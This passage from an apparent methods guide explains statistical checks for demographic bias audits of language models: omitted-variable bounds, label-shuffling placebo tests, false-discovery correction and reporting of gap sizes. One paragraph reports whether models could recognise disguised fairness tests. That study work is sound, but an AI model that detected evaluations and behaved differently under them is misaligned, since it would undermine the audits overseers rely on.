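The E-value depends on how the researcher describes the outcome. The same classifier is right on 92% of group A's reviews and 89% of group B's, a ratio of 1.034, which gives an E-value of only 1.22. There is no general threshold for a reassuring E-value. A value of 2 may be high if the strongest measured feature has ratios of 1.2, but low if topic has ratios of 5. Researchers should calculate a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1, because the first ignores sampling error. Neither E-value accounts for selection bias or wrong group labels. For salaries, the formula in dollars is easier to interpret.

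### Bounds for everything the analysis leaves out

Text contains so many features that it may be better to consider all the missing information together. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use a bound of this form:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Researchers can estimate σ and ν from their data. These come from the measures of fidelity and overlap in the same team's work on isolated effects: σ² is the variation in the outcome that the measured features leave unexplained, and ν² grows as overlap gets worse. The other three quantities describe the missing information, so researchers have to assume values for them:

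- *C*_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the missing information would explain.
- *C*_D² is the proportion by which including it would increase ν².
- ρ measures how closely its effects on the outcome and on group membership are connected. The worst case is 1.

Suppose the unexplained variation in suggested salaries has a standard deviation of $1,300. If the groups are the same size and the measured features don't predict group membership, ν² is 4. When *C*_Y² and *C*_D² are both 5%, the bias is then at most 0.05 × $1,300 × 2 = $130. Both would have to be about 14% for the bias to account for a $360 gap. But if a classifier could use the measured features to separate the groups with 99% accuracy, ν² would be about 101. With the same standard deviation, the 5% values would then allow a bias of about $650, so poor overlap between the groups makes a result much more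 vulnerable to missing information.

Lin and colleagues designed this version to bound how badly a language model might perform on a new kind of text, not to study gaps between groups. It extends earlier bounds on causal effects, which are closer to what an auditor needs. To choose realistic values, a researcher can leave out a measured feature such as topic, calculate the values it would have if it were hidden, and use those as a benchmark. This is only a guide, because the missing information could have a stronger effect than anything the researcher measured.

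The same paper distinguishes information outside the text, such as facts about the writer, from information that is lost when an analysis reduces the text to numbers. The model under study receives only text, so a researcher can look for missing features by reading the conversations where the analysis predicted the model's output least accurately.

### Shuffling the group labels

To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, researchers can run a placebo test with random group labels:

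1. Keep every text and every model output as it is.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the people, giving all of a person's texts the same new label.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels.
4. Do this at least 1,000 times and count how often the placebo gap is at least as large as the real one, ignoring its sign.

If *k* of *N* placebo gaps are that large, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{N + 1}$$

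Shuffling the demographic labels among texts instead of people would give different labels to conversations by the same person, so the placebo gaps would be too small. If they were too small by the factor of 1.6 estimated for PRISM, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 22% of the time.

The test can also show when a sample is too small. Ten conversations can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for a gap in either direction is 2/252, or about 0.008. Two groups of this size, which Weeber and colleagues used, could therefore at best barely pass their threshold of 0.01, however many questions followed each conversation.

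Shuffling the group labels removes every link between group and text, including those due to topic. A gap caused entirely by topic will therefore pass the test. To check for a gap that topic doesn't explain, the researcher can shuffle labels only among people who discussed similar topics.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used another kind of placebo in an experiment with five current models. The models judged applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care under names that suggested different groups. In the placebo condition, the researchers took names that all suggested the same race and gender and divided them into made-up groups.

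Without the placebo requests, the models would have seemed able to recognise a disguised test. When asked to choose the purpose of a request from a list, they classified 70% of the disguised tests as tests of fairness, but also 74% of the placebo requests. When they had no list to choose from, they described only 2% of the disguised tests that way.

Another check is to add a known gap to the data and test whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 to the medical rankings, they estimated it at 0.48. They estimated an added gap of 0.25 at 0.19. For added gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence intervals included zero, so their analysis could easily have missed real gaps of that size.

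The researchers also found confounding in their own experiment. In one part, which used reworded instructions, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than white names. The schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

### Counting significant results

Kearney and colleagues reported the share of questions with a significant difference between groups. About five of the 102 medical questions should show one by chance alone. If the questions were independent, chance would rarely produce more than 10.

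They are not independent, because the same conversations precede every question. Suppose the women in a sample happen to have had a few conversations that make a model more cautious. The model may then be more likely to recommend a doctor on dozens of questions at once. The average number of false positives is still five, but the number in any one study can vary widely. The table shows what happens if the test results for any two questions have the same correlation:

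| Correlation | Average number significant | Median | Chance of more than 20 | Chance of more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 5 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 2 | 5–6% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 0 | 8% | 3% |

Shuffling labels among people gives the right baseline even if the researcher doesn't know the correlation. The researcher counts the significant questions in each shuffle, then compares the count from the real labels with the counts from the shuffles.

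The largest shares of questions with significant differences in Kearney and colleagues' study, above 50%, are probably not all due to chance, especially since Neplenbroek and colleagues also found significant gaps after correcting for multiple tests. The smaller shares are less convincing, such as the roughly 10% to 20% of questions on which answers to non-binary participants differed significantly from answers to men. At a correlation of 0.5, chance would produce significant differences on more than 10 medical questions about 14% of the time. The pattern appeared in all five domains, but the data for each domain came from the same 21 non-binary participants.

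The share also depends on sample size. A $100 gap may be significant in a comparison of 600 women with 600 men but not in a comparison with 21 non-binary people. A lower share for a small group is therefore not evidence that the model treats that group more equally.

Researchers who test many groups, questions and models also need to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

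$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The *k* smallest p-values then count as significant. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30 and the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the first three pass. Four would pass without correction, and only one with Bonferroni.

Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant. One comparison found a gap of 0.045 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, in favour of Black applicants for credit, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.074. Its p-value of roughly 0.003 would have been significant on its own, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be at most 0.05/36, or 0.0014, to be significant. The correction weakens the evidence for this gap but does not show that the gap is zero.

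### Reporting the size of a gap

A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter. In Tonneau and colleagues' adjusted results for Llama, salary suggestions for Black users were $164 higher than those for white users, with a standard error of $6. The gap is about 0.2% of an $85,000 salary. A small study may also fail to detect a large gap.

A confidence interval shows the estimated size of a gap and the uncertainty around it. If a gap of $360 has a standard error of $150, the 95% interval runs from about $66 to $654. The result is statistically significant, but the true gap could be much smaller than the estimate or nearly twice as large.

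Comparing the gap with other differences also helps. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the gaps between groups were much smaller than the change from adding any conversation. Placebo gaps from label shuffling are a fairer comparison than differences between single conversations, because they come from groups of the same size as the real ones. If 95% of the placebo gaps lie between −$150 and $150, a real gap of $360 is well outside that range. The range of gaps across identity signals and models shows how much the result depends on the design.

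A study that finds no significant gap should report how large a gap it could have missed. The smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first ranking test for job applications, this was 0.25 positions, almost four times the published gap of 0.067 they wanted to check, so finding no significant gap was weak evidence against the published one. After they added 12,000 ranked applications, the 90% interval ruled out any penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. They had set 0.067 as the limit before adding the applications, so they could conclude that any penalty in this test was smaller than the published one.

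### What to report

1. The question, the target population, and which differences the analysis adjusts for and why.
2. The number of people and texts in each group, and the effective sample size after any weighting.
3. The gap before and after adjustment, in dollars or percentage points, with intervals that account for several texts by the same person.
4. Separate results for each identity signal and model.
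5. How strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the gap, compared with the strongest measured features.
6. The range of placebo gaps from shuffling labels among people.
7. Every comparison the researchers made, including those without a significant difference, and how they corrected for the number of tests.
8. For any finding of "no gap", the largest gap the data cannot rule out.
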